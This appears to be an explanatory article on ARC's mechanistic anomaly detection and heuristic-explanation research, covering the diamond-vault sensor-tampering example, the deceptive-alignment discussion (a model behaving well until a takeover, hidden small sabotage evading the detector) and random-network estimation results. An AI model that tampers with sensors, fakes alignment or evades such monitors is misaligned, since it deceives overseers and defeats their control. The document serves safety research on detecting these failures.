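In the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano describes ARC's earlier penalties as simple options that avoided hard philosophical problems. The new approach must address one of those problems, because it requires a formal account of what it means for something to happen for the usual reason.

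### The normal reason

A picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels. The forecasts for different cameras show the diamond consistently from different angles and from frame to frame. A predictor would not produce this pattern by chance, so there should be an explanation for it.

One possible explanation is that training made the predictor match reality, and real diamonds stay where they are. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation and sets it aside. After training, the weights alone determine what the predictor does with an input, so the weights and the typical inputs should be enough to explain the pattern. He calls an explanation based on these mechanistic. It doesn't have to be a proof or be readable by people, but ARC had no adequate definition of it in 2022.

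The explanation would depend on the predictor. One might treat objects as basic and assume that they last. Another might simulate physics, in which case the diamond looks the same in every frame because photons keep bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose the explanation is the one about photons, and a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image now stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. If the thief tampers with the camera instead, the explanation fails at a different point, since the camera no longer records those photons.

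Even an atomically perfect replica would not fit the explanation. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas a swap is a huge disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have the camera still show a diamond for the normal reason. If some action did achieve this, he thinks we could plausibly define it as not stealing the diamond.

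### How this differs from looking for outliers

The method starts from three things:

- a function $f$, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as "the diamond appears safe"
- a trusted set $D$ of inputs on which the good-looking output is known to arise for the right reason
- a new input $x^*$

The question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain why $f$ varies on $D$. Here $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average of $f$ over $D$. In an invented example, $f$ is a safety score that averages 0.80 on $D$ and mostly rises and falls with the lighting. A new plan scores 0.95, and its lighting accounts for only 0.02 of the extra 0.15. The remaining 0.13 needs another explanation, and tampering is one candidate.

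Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu gives the example of a factory that rejects any widget more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way. A model that has learned to add can use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has received before, even though those inputs are outliers. A model can also process an ordinary input in an unusual way.

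A simple approach is to look for outliers among the activations. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC gives two reasons to go beyond this. Some directions in the activations affect the model's behaviour much more than others, and what makes a case anomalous may not be a linear function of the activations. ARC would rather find features that causally explain why the model does well on $D$, such as the product of three activations. It would then check whether predictions based on the same features account for the model's reward on $x^*$.

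### The algorithm

A real model probably has many mechanisms that make the diamond appear safe, and tampering may be one of them. Even if $D$ contains no actual tampering, tampering may have some small probability in the situations that $D$ was drawn from, so a complete explanation would include it. Nobody knows which parts of the explanation are the bad ones. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes to consider every selection of parts that could be the complete set of good ones:

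1. Find an explanation of why the diamond usually appears safe on $D$.
2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the total probability of tampering and other bad reasons on $D$.
3. Call a sub-explanation, which keeps some of the mechanisms and ignores the rest, "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the effect on $D$.
4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of that appearance.
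5. If some plausibly good sub-explanation fails to account for it, treat the input as suspicious.

In the simplest case there are $N$ separate mechanisms with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. A set $S$ of them is plausibly good if

$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\;\geq\;(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k$$

and the score of the new input is

$$m(x^*)=\min_{S\text{ plausibly good}}\;\sum_{k\in S}r_k(x^*)$$

where $r_k(x^*)$ is the share of the effect on $x^*$ for which mechanism $k$ is responsible. A score of 1 means that even the least favourable set accounts for the whole effect. A score of 0 means that some plausibly good set accounts for none of it.

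Suppose there are four mechanisms, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001. The first column below gives an invented story for each, which the algorithm isn't given. The last three columns give the scores of a new input due entirely to that mechanism.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability | $\varepsilon=0.0005$ | $\varepsilon=0.005$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
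| The lock holds | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The alarm frightens the thief away | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The thief tampers with the camera | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With $\varepsilon=0.005$, a plausibly good set has to cover at least 0.995 of the effect. It can leave out the tampering, which has probability 0.001, but no other mechanism, so the algorithm flags only the tampering. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a set can also leave out the alarm. The algorithm then flags 10% of cases like those in $D$, and 99 out of 100 flags are false positives. With $\varepsilon=0.0005$, a set can't leave out any mechanism, so the algorithm doesn't flag the tampering.

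People therefore need a fairly good upper limit on how common bad reasons are in $D$. Xu suggests that if a million samples contain no bad behaviour, its true rate is unlikely to be much higher than one in a million. But this assumes that people would have noticed any bad behaviour in the samples, so it can't rule out tampering that fools everyone. To rule that out, people have to choose situations in which such tampering is very unlikely.

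Even a correct $\varepsilon$ can cause false alarms if the normal reason has many small parts. Christiano imagines a billion equally common kinds of object permanence and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion. A plausibly good set can leave out any one kind, so the algorithm can't distinguish a case that depends on that kind from tampering. Taken literally, this means it flags every normal case. He considers such failures mild and manageable, because people could choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ or have the AI produce plans that match the normal mix of reasons. However, a smaller $\varepsilon$ is an option only if tampering is even rarer.

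The result also depends on which sub-explanations the algorithm may consider. Choosing one has to be like picking terms from a sum. If the algorithm could instead pick individual cases, it would flag every input, because it could always choose "everything except this input", which covers nearly all of $D$ but not $x^*$.

### A clever defence also looks unusual

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the AI then stops its first thief with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that played no part in $D$, so the algorithm may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

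This is a serious problem for a system meant for new tasks. In a comment on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Vaniver argues that important cases are typically like this. For example, a new cancer drug can't cure a patient for the normal reason if no drug has cured that cancer before. Christiano replies that people want the patient to *appear* healthy for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but the patient can *be* healthy for an unusual reason, such as a new drug.

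Part of the answer is to choose $f$ narrowly. In the interview with Filan, Xu considers an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls and must now beat the devil at chess to keep it. If $f$ included the AI's planning, the chess would probably count as a new mechanism. Xu would rather leave the planning out and look only at why the chosen action leads to a diamond on camera. But the chess game keeps the diamond in place, so it is still among the causes of the image and might trigger an alarm anyway.

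Christiano thinks the method would be useful even with this limitation. An AI could still carry out plans that no human understands, as long as the diamond shows up on camera through the usual mechanism. For some uses, it may also be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to review. Mostly, though, he hopes to solve the problem with more sensors.

### Using two sensors to locate the diamond

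Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate as well as in front of a camera. In Xu's example, the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor detects it 50% of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would detect a diamond in only 25% of cases. Instead, both detect it in 50%, because the same diamond affects both sensors.

This approach defines "the diamond is safe" as the last common cause of the two readings, meaning the last point at which their causal histories overlap. The history before that point can be arbitrarily unusual. A clever defence keeps the diamond safe, and the safe diamond then affects both sensors in the usual way. A thief who tampers separately with the camera and the plate produces the same readings without a safe diamond causing them.

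To apply this, the Alignment Research Center changes the test. A sub-explanation must still account for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases on $D$ in which both sensors show a diamond, but it must now also account for each sensor's reading on $x^*$ separately. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the algorithm looks for the one that least accounts for the two readings occurring *together* on $x^*$.

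After a clever defence, a sub-explanation must include the link from the defence to the safe diamond to account for the separate readings. To account for $D$, it must also include the link from a safe diamond to both sensors agreeing. Together these links account for the agreement on the new input, so the algorithm doesn't flag the defence.

After tampering, a sub-explanation can include the links from the tampering to the camera and to the plate but leave out their joint effect. Xu admits that this sounds contradictory, since both sensors obviously show a diamond if each one does. It is possible because the explanations ARC has in mind are approximate and can omit obvious conclusions. For example, an explanation could include the assumption that the two sensors never go wrong at the same time. If each goes wrong independently in one case in a thousand, this assumption is false only once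 in a million cases on $D$, so it barely reduces the explanation's accuracy there. On the tampered input the assumption is wrong, and the algorithm flags the difference.

Xu also describes a vault with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the thief. The fourth makes one sensor show a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors show a diamond would select the last two levers, for $2. If the search also requires the agreement between the sensors to follow from the mechanisms needed to explain $D$, the cheapest plan is to build the wall for $3.

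This repair is incomplete when both acts of tampering have the same cause. Filan points out that "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" would explain why they agree. Xu answers that wanting a result doesn't bring it about, so a proper explanation has to describe how the action changed each sensor, though he says he finds this part of the problem confusing. A fake diamond with the right look and weight seems even harder to flag, because it affects both sensors through a single object, just as the real diamond does. Christiano treats the two sensors as the simplest example and expects the real world to offer a much richer set of relationships for identifying the diamond.

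Better sensors raise a similar difficulty. Xu expects an AI trained with five cameras to ignore a sixth added later. People would have to collect a new trusted set, using the five old cameras to check that all is well. This works if the sensors change gradually, but not if someone replaces them all at once.

### Catching a model that has been pretending

Christiano hopes that the same method could detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal, which it may pursue later. The Alignment Research Center's example is a video predictor whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. It makes accurate forecasts in training because it concludes that it has to do so to survive, then makes false ones after deployment to help a robot rebellion.

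Both kinds of forecast use the same parts of the model, so a detector that only checked which parts were active might miss the change. But on $D$ the forecasts vary because the model's beliefs vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays the same. In the rebellion, the forecasts vary because of the model's strategy.

Vikrant Varma, in the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, objects that deceptive reasoning might already be part of the normal explanation. The model might have read about anomaly detection, for example, and behaved well in training for that reason. Christiano answers with the following argument:

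1. On every trusted input, the model considers whether to tell the truth or to turn against people, and decides to tell the truth.
2. A good explanation of its behaviour on $D$ has to include this decision, since otherwise it would fail to match what the model does.
3. A sub-explanation can replace the decision with the constant "tell the truth" and account for $D$ equally well.
4. On a new input where the model decides to lie, this sub-explanation can't account for the lie, so the algorithm flags the output.

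Filan gives the example of a model that plans from the start to behave well for 49 days and take over on day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, the check for day 50 always gives the same result, and an explanation of the model's good behaviour has to rely on that result. The result changes on day 50, and the algorithm can flag the change even if nobody knows what the model is about to do.

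A harmless fact can also stay constant throughout training. If a model was trained entirely before 2024, the algorithm might raise a false alarm on January 1, 2024, just because the year is new.

Xu therefore separates two versions of the task. If new inputs come from the same distribution as $D$, anything the model hasn't done before is rare, so people can examine every alarm. They can add harmless mechanisms to the list of normal ones and retrain the model if they find a betrayal. If the inputs come from a different distribution, harmless novelties may be common, and this procedure may produce too many alarms to be useful.

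Even a correct alarm may not be enough. Briefly shutting down the system could itself cause a catastrophe if something important depends on it. In some cases, people may also be unable to work out what the model should have done, even when they know from the alarm where to look. Christiano says such situations would need another safeguard.

### Acting for the same reason all along

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, criticised its plans in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 series he wrote after leaving. He argues that a deceptive model may betray people for exactly the same reason that it used to behave well. In both cases it does whatever is most useful at that moment for gaining power in the long run. A broad definition of "the usual reason" would therefore include the betrayal, while a narrow one would exclude a lot of harmless behaviour.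 Matolcsi says he never understood why ARC believes there has to be a line between the betrayal and the harmless behaviour.

Christiano's reply to Varma partly answers this. The algorithm looks for any plausibly good sub-explanation that fails on the new input, so it doesn't have to settle on one description of the reason. If one sub-explanation treats "tell the truth" as a constant, the algorithm can flag the betrayal even though a broader one, "the model pursues power", covers both cases. But a sub-explanation could treat the current year as a constant in the same way. Searching this way therefore makes the algorithm more likely to catch the betrayal, but also produces more false alarms.

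It also assumes that the model never misbehaved in training. Matolcsi suspects that a deceptive model might already have committed small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed. If these account for 1% of the effect on $D$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, every plausibly good sub-explanation has to include some of the sabotage. A later betrayal that uses the same mechanism could then pass as normal.

### False alarms and half-finished tampering

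Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common. In his example, a thief attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in $D$, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. He finds it hard to believe that any rule would count this as the usual reason and still count tampering as unusual. He suspects that even a thief with a slightly different drill could set off an alarm. Others at ARC expected that only something more outlandish would. Matolcsi wonders whether this is a real disagreement, since nobody has a working algorithm.

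By the time he left, ARC had another idea for distinguishing tampering from unusual but honest behaviour. Tampering that stops halfway tends to make the cameras contradict each other. If the AI alters only one of the two cameras, that one shows the diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. If the AI half-finishes an honest defence, the thief may get away with the diamond, but both cameras will show that it is gone. Researchers could therefore remove parts of a plan, use the predictor to find out what the cameras would show, and look for contradictions.

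Matolcsi likes the idea but raises several problems with it:

- A plan with $n$ actions has $2^n$ subsets, so checking them all is impossible for a long plan. (He thinks a more efficient search could probably deal with this.)
- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras or build another AI to do it. Removing some of its own actions might then stop the tampering altogether and never produce a contradiction.
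- The thief might be the one who tampers with the cameras, while the AI defends them. Half of an honest defence would then protect one camera and leave the other showing a false picture, so the test would flag the AI's plan.

ARC might get around the problem of hired helpers by removing parts of the *explanation* of why a plan works, such as "the helpers will alter the second camera". Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea what the cameras should show once that fact is removed. ARC had no answer to the case where the thief does the tampering, and acknowledged this as a weakness.

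He is also pessimistic about an easier version of the task, which ARC calls safe distillation. In this version, a trusted model is too slow for everyday use, so people train a faster model to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, so nobody has to decide what counts as an unusual reason. The detector has to notice the difference without running the slow model.

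For example, the slow model could be a program that finds the best chess move by searching through every possible continuation, and the fast model could be a neural network that plays well. The two often choose the same move. To detect a deliberately bad move, ARC hoped to find parts of the network that correspond to parts of the search. Matolcsi can't imagine what such a correspondence would look like. Most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed a slow but reliable judge of this kind.

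In a reply to the first part of the series, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, listed false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that concerned him most, although he noted that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them. Hilton justifies ARC's research by a more modest goal, a theory of explanation that people can convincingly apply to neural networks. He expects it to be useful for something, and sees anomaly detection mainly as a proof of concept that ARC may revise.

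Christiano added his own replies in 2026. He agreed that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, people can't be sure that the new one is aligned, and said that ARC's methods would not guarantee its alignment. Most of his other replies concern how to find explanations, and none of them explains how to recognise a harmless novelty.

### Whether the proposal could turn out to be wrong

In the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Ramana Kumar questions the basic idea. Instead of object permanence, the predictor might contain a different rule that agrees with it on $D$. On a new input, that same rule might make the diamond look safe after it had been stolen. The normal explanation would still apply, so the algorithm would miss the theft.

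Christiano is willing to assume that the predictor's concepts are as strange as possible, but he couldn't construct a case like this and tentatively believes none exists. He asks what is happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuit in the predictor could represent both the usual explanation and the new one. He is much less worried if the predictor is mistaken about what the camera will show, because developers can train it on the new data.

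Kumar then makes the opposite complaint, that the proposal can't fail. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for a safe-looking diamond still applies. But if the predictor knows this, the usual explanation doesn't apply. On this view, ARC has only redefined "knows" in terms of explanations.

Christiano replies that researchers can look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation distinguishes them. They can also avoid the word "know" and look for a trained model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, where no explanation distinguishes this from normal behaviour. If ARC finds a workable notion of explanation, people can test it on real networks, including ones with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

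This answers the objection that the proposal is true by definition. It doesn't make the proposal much easier to test, because most of these checks depend on a definition of explanation that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet have. The method must also work with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats this as a separate question, because a planner can't use the difference between good outcomes and ones that only look good unless it can detect that difference.

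### Where the proposal stands in 2026

In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing". If the approach worked at all, he expected it to work in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.

Three years later, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no algorithm for mechanistic anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI and marks only this one as optional. He says nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't begin to explain how it would work, and doesn't get the impression that anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models achieve a low loss.

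Winer still thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. It might also help people decide what to align an AI to, since they could ask for a world that looks good because it is good.

Christiano returned to lead ARC later that summer. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he writes that he still expects mechanistic explanations to help developers define a loss in terms of what caused their observations. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he thinks the main obstacle will probably be finding the explanations at all.

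## What counts as an explanation, and whether one can be found

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs an explanation of why the diamond usually appears safe, but people don't need to be able to read it. ARC has in mind a formal text, possibly as long as the network's list of weights, that an algorithm uses to estimate how the network behaves. A better explanation makes these estimates more accurate.

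### Independent until someone finds a connection

ARC's starting point, in its 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, was the way mathematicians make estimates without a proof. For example, they have long believed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do, because of a simple calculation. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in $(\ln x)^2$ cases. Below a million, that gives

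$$\int_2^{10^6}\frac{dx}{(\ln x)^2}\approx 6{,}247$$

pairs, and the total grows without limit as the range gets larger. The true count below a million is 8,169.

The estimate is too low because the two events are connected. If $n$ is a prime above 2, it is odd, so $n+2$ is odd too and has twice the usual chance of being prime. This raises the estimate to about 12,500. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 9,400, because a random number has a two-in-three chance of not being divisible by 3, but $n+2$ has only a one-in-two chance when $n$ is a large prime. Doing the same for 5, 7 and all the larger primes gives 8,248, which is within about 1% of the true count.

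The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It treats quantities as independent by default, and anyone can revise it by pointing out a connection. A proof never needs revising, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that don't matter, and assume the worst about each. Researchers had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, but their shorter proofs gave much weaker bounds. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that approximated the interactions instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy.

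However, a heuristic argument can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important connection. To address this, ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if a computation does something extremely unlikely according to a heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it. Adding that reason to the argument should correct the estimate.

### Two neurons by hand

ARC's main heuristic argument for neural networks is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian (bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution is from one. The algorithm starts with the input distribution's cumulants and uses each layer's cumulants to estimate the next layer's, without running the network on any input.

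For a small worked example, take two independent inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A layer of two neurons computes

$$z_1=x_1,\qquad z_2=0.6x_1+0.8x_2$$

and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to give $h_1=\max(z_1,0)$ and $h_2=\max(z_2,0)$. The output is $y=\max(h_1-h_2,0)$. The task is to estimate its average.

1. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is 0.6 because both depend on $x_1$.
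2. After the ReLU, each neuron has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and variance $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$.
3. For the covariance of $h_1$ and $h_2$, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a series in powers of the covariance before the ReLU. Its first two terms here are

$$\tfrac14(0.6)+\tfrac1{4\pi}(0.6)^2\approx0.150+0.029=0.179$$

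4. The difference $h_1-h_2$ therefore has mean 0 and variance $0.341+0.341-2(0.179)=0.324$.
5. If that difference were Gaussian, the average of $y$ would be its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.227.

| Method | Average of $y$ |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.227 |
| Exact calculation | 0.178 |

Including the covariance removes about two thirds of the error. The rest comes from step 5. Both neurons are zero about 35% of the time, so their difference is exactly zero at least that often, which never happens with a Gaussian. Third- and higher-order cumulants would account for some of this. In a wide random network, each neuron sums many inputs, so its total is much closer to Gaussian and a few low-order cumulants describe its distribution fairly well.

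### Scoring an explanation

ARC proposes comparing explanations by surprise accounting, in which a lower total surprise is better. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An explanation's total is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things had to work out for no apparent reason, plus the surprise of the behaviour once the explanation is known.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each TRUE output across the 256 possible inputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads.

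| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Behaviour (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, which explains the large saving in the second row. The last row explains the behaviour completely. One half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so one of them always outputs TRUE.

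The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the final explanation, but by itself it saves less than a tenth of a bit. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, and a saving this small would do little to steer a search that works by incremental improvement toward the pattern.

The score can also be used to decide when a list of memorised answers is a good enough explanation. Listing all 256 of the circuit's outputs would save nothing, but if a network has simply memorised unrelated facts, there may be no explanation shorter than the list.

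Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, is an alternative way to test explanations. A researcher states which features of the input each part of a network responds to. If a neuron is supposed to respond only to whether a sentence is in French, replacing its activation on one French sentence with its activation on any other should make no difference. The test makes many such replacements at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

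This works well for hypotheses that people can write down. But researchers run the test on a sample of inputs, so it can't reveal much about behaviour that the sample never triggers. ARC wants to estimate that behaviour from the weights.

### Competing with random sampling

For several years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no standard for deciding whether a heuristic estimate was accurate enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopts the standard that the estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

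The comparison matters most for rare events. Suppose developers have a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and want to train the model until catastrophes are almost impossible. They need to know how likely a catastrophe is. ARC imagines a detector that goes off only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

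$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Measuring this by sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million samples in all.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose that once in a billion cases, the model carries out a plan that makes all three hold at once. A catastrophe is then a billion times more likely than the estimate, yet each condition alone is only 0.1% more common than before. The three million samples would almost certainly not reveal this, so an adequate explanation has to include the plan.

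ARC also requires the estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it hasn't formally defined. ARC's Michael Winer explains the idea by asking how many of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator starts at 50%, because there is no initial reason to expect more even than odd. It treats the numbers as independent, so the sample doesn't change its estimate for the numbers that weren't checked. The sample contains 20 more than expected, which raises the estimate for all of the roughly one billion numbers to 50.000002%.

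A mechanistic estimator can choose which cases to check at random, but it can't assume that the unchecked cases resemble them. That is the right approach in this example. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis implies that the imbalance is about as small as it would be for independent coin tosses. If there had been a real bias, though, sampling would have detected it, while the mechanistic estimator would have needed an explanation of it.

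ARC doesn't want an estimator to treat a model's good behaviour on a million test inputs as good evidence about other inputs. This requirement makes more sense for a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test, because its behaviour on those inputs would be poor evidence about the rest.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\pi$ be an explanation that is not much longer than $\theta$. The network's input has two parts, a context $c$ and a random part $x$. The principle states that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator $G$, and for every choice of weights an explanation $\pi$, such that

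$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\leq\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The left side is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The estimator can use about as much computation as running those samples would.

The context is random so that $\pi$ can't just contain the answer, as it could if the estimator only had to find one average. There are far too many answers to list, so $\pi$ has to describe something more general about the network.

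ARC defends the principle by arguing that any difference large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 in 49% of cases, although a simple heuristic argument gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that different parts of the circuit use the same inputs and are therefore correlated, which an explanation can include. Or it might be that only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1 for no deeper reason. In that case, if the explanation identifies the ten bits, the estimator can check the combinations itself.

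If the estimator has time for just 512 of the combinations, it does only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle says only that the estimator can match sampling in every case, and why ARC expects it to do much better only for networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

An explanation that exists but that nobody can find is of little use. In a stronger version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of computation. Training would then cost about twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. (Watching the training may also be necessary because a finished network's weights could be obfuscated.)

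### Results for random networks

ARC had already studied rare outputs in real language models. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the chance that a small transformer would produce a particular unlikely word. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to its tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a mixed result for ARC because importance sampling still relies on running the model on particular inputs.

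The clearest success so far concerns random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In an MLP, each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer and applies a simple function such as the ReLU. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues chose the weights at random and estimated the average output over Gaussian inputs. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. They proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$ for networks of fixed depth whose neurons apply polynomials, as long as the required error is small enough.

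They also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The new algorithm had an even larger advantage with rare events. Sampling $N$ inputs gives almost no information about probabilities far below $1/N$. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$. The researchers also trained a network to imitate another by running gradient descent on these estimates instead of on samples. This worked but was no better than ordinary training.

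Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so ARC hopes to begin with an estimator for random networks and update it at each step of training. Hilton expects the updating to be much harder.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Even for random networks, the algorithm gets worse as the number of layers grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if it tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions, launched a public contest to find a better algorithm. Contestants write a program that takes a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd multiplies the program's squared error by the share of the computing budget it used,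 counting any share below half as half, and the lowest score wins.

Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether (Alignment Research Center, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The first phase offered $50,000 in prizes and used much deeper networks than the warm-up (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best entries tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

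| Networks | Neurons per layer ($n$) | Hidden layers ($L$) | $L/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment by Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Contest warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Contest phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Contest phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

The last column helps to explain the change. In phase 2, $L/n$ returned to its value in the experiment where cumulant propagation did well, although sixteen layers may still be difficult for other reasons. If a mechanistic method wins phase 2, the choice of network will be part of the reason. The matching sampling principle is only that a good enough estimator exists, so the phase 1 result doesn't refute it. But despite a strong incentive, contestants didn't find a mechanistic method that beat sampling on deep, fairly narrow networks.

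Submissions for phase 2 closed on October 17, 2026. At least one team had built its entry on third-order cumulant propagation. As of November 12, the Alignment Research Center had not posted any results on its blog.

### Trained networks and real data

Nobody has yet produced a mechanistic estimate of a realistic trained network that matches sampling. The Alignment Research Center calls this challenging "even for tiny models". Training can create the kinds of connection that a heuristic argument ignores by default.

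In 2025, ARC studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which gradient descent trains only the weights from that layer to the output. Cumulant propagation may fail even in this network, because the trained weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC found a way to add the missing information to the explanation as tables of coefficients. To compute an estimate from these tables, the algorithm must sum an infinite series, and by late 2025 ARC could do this efficiently only when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input.

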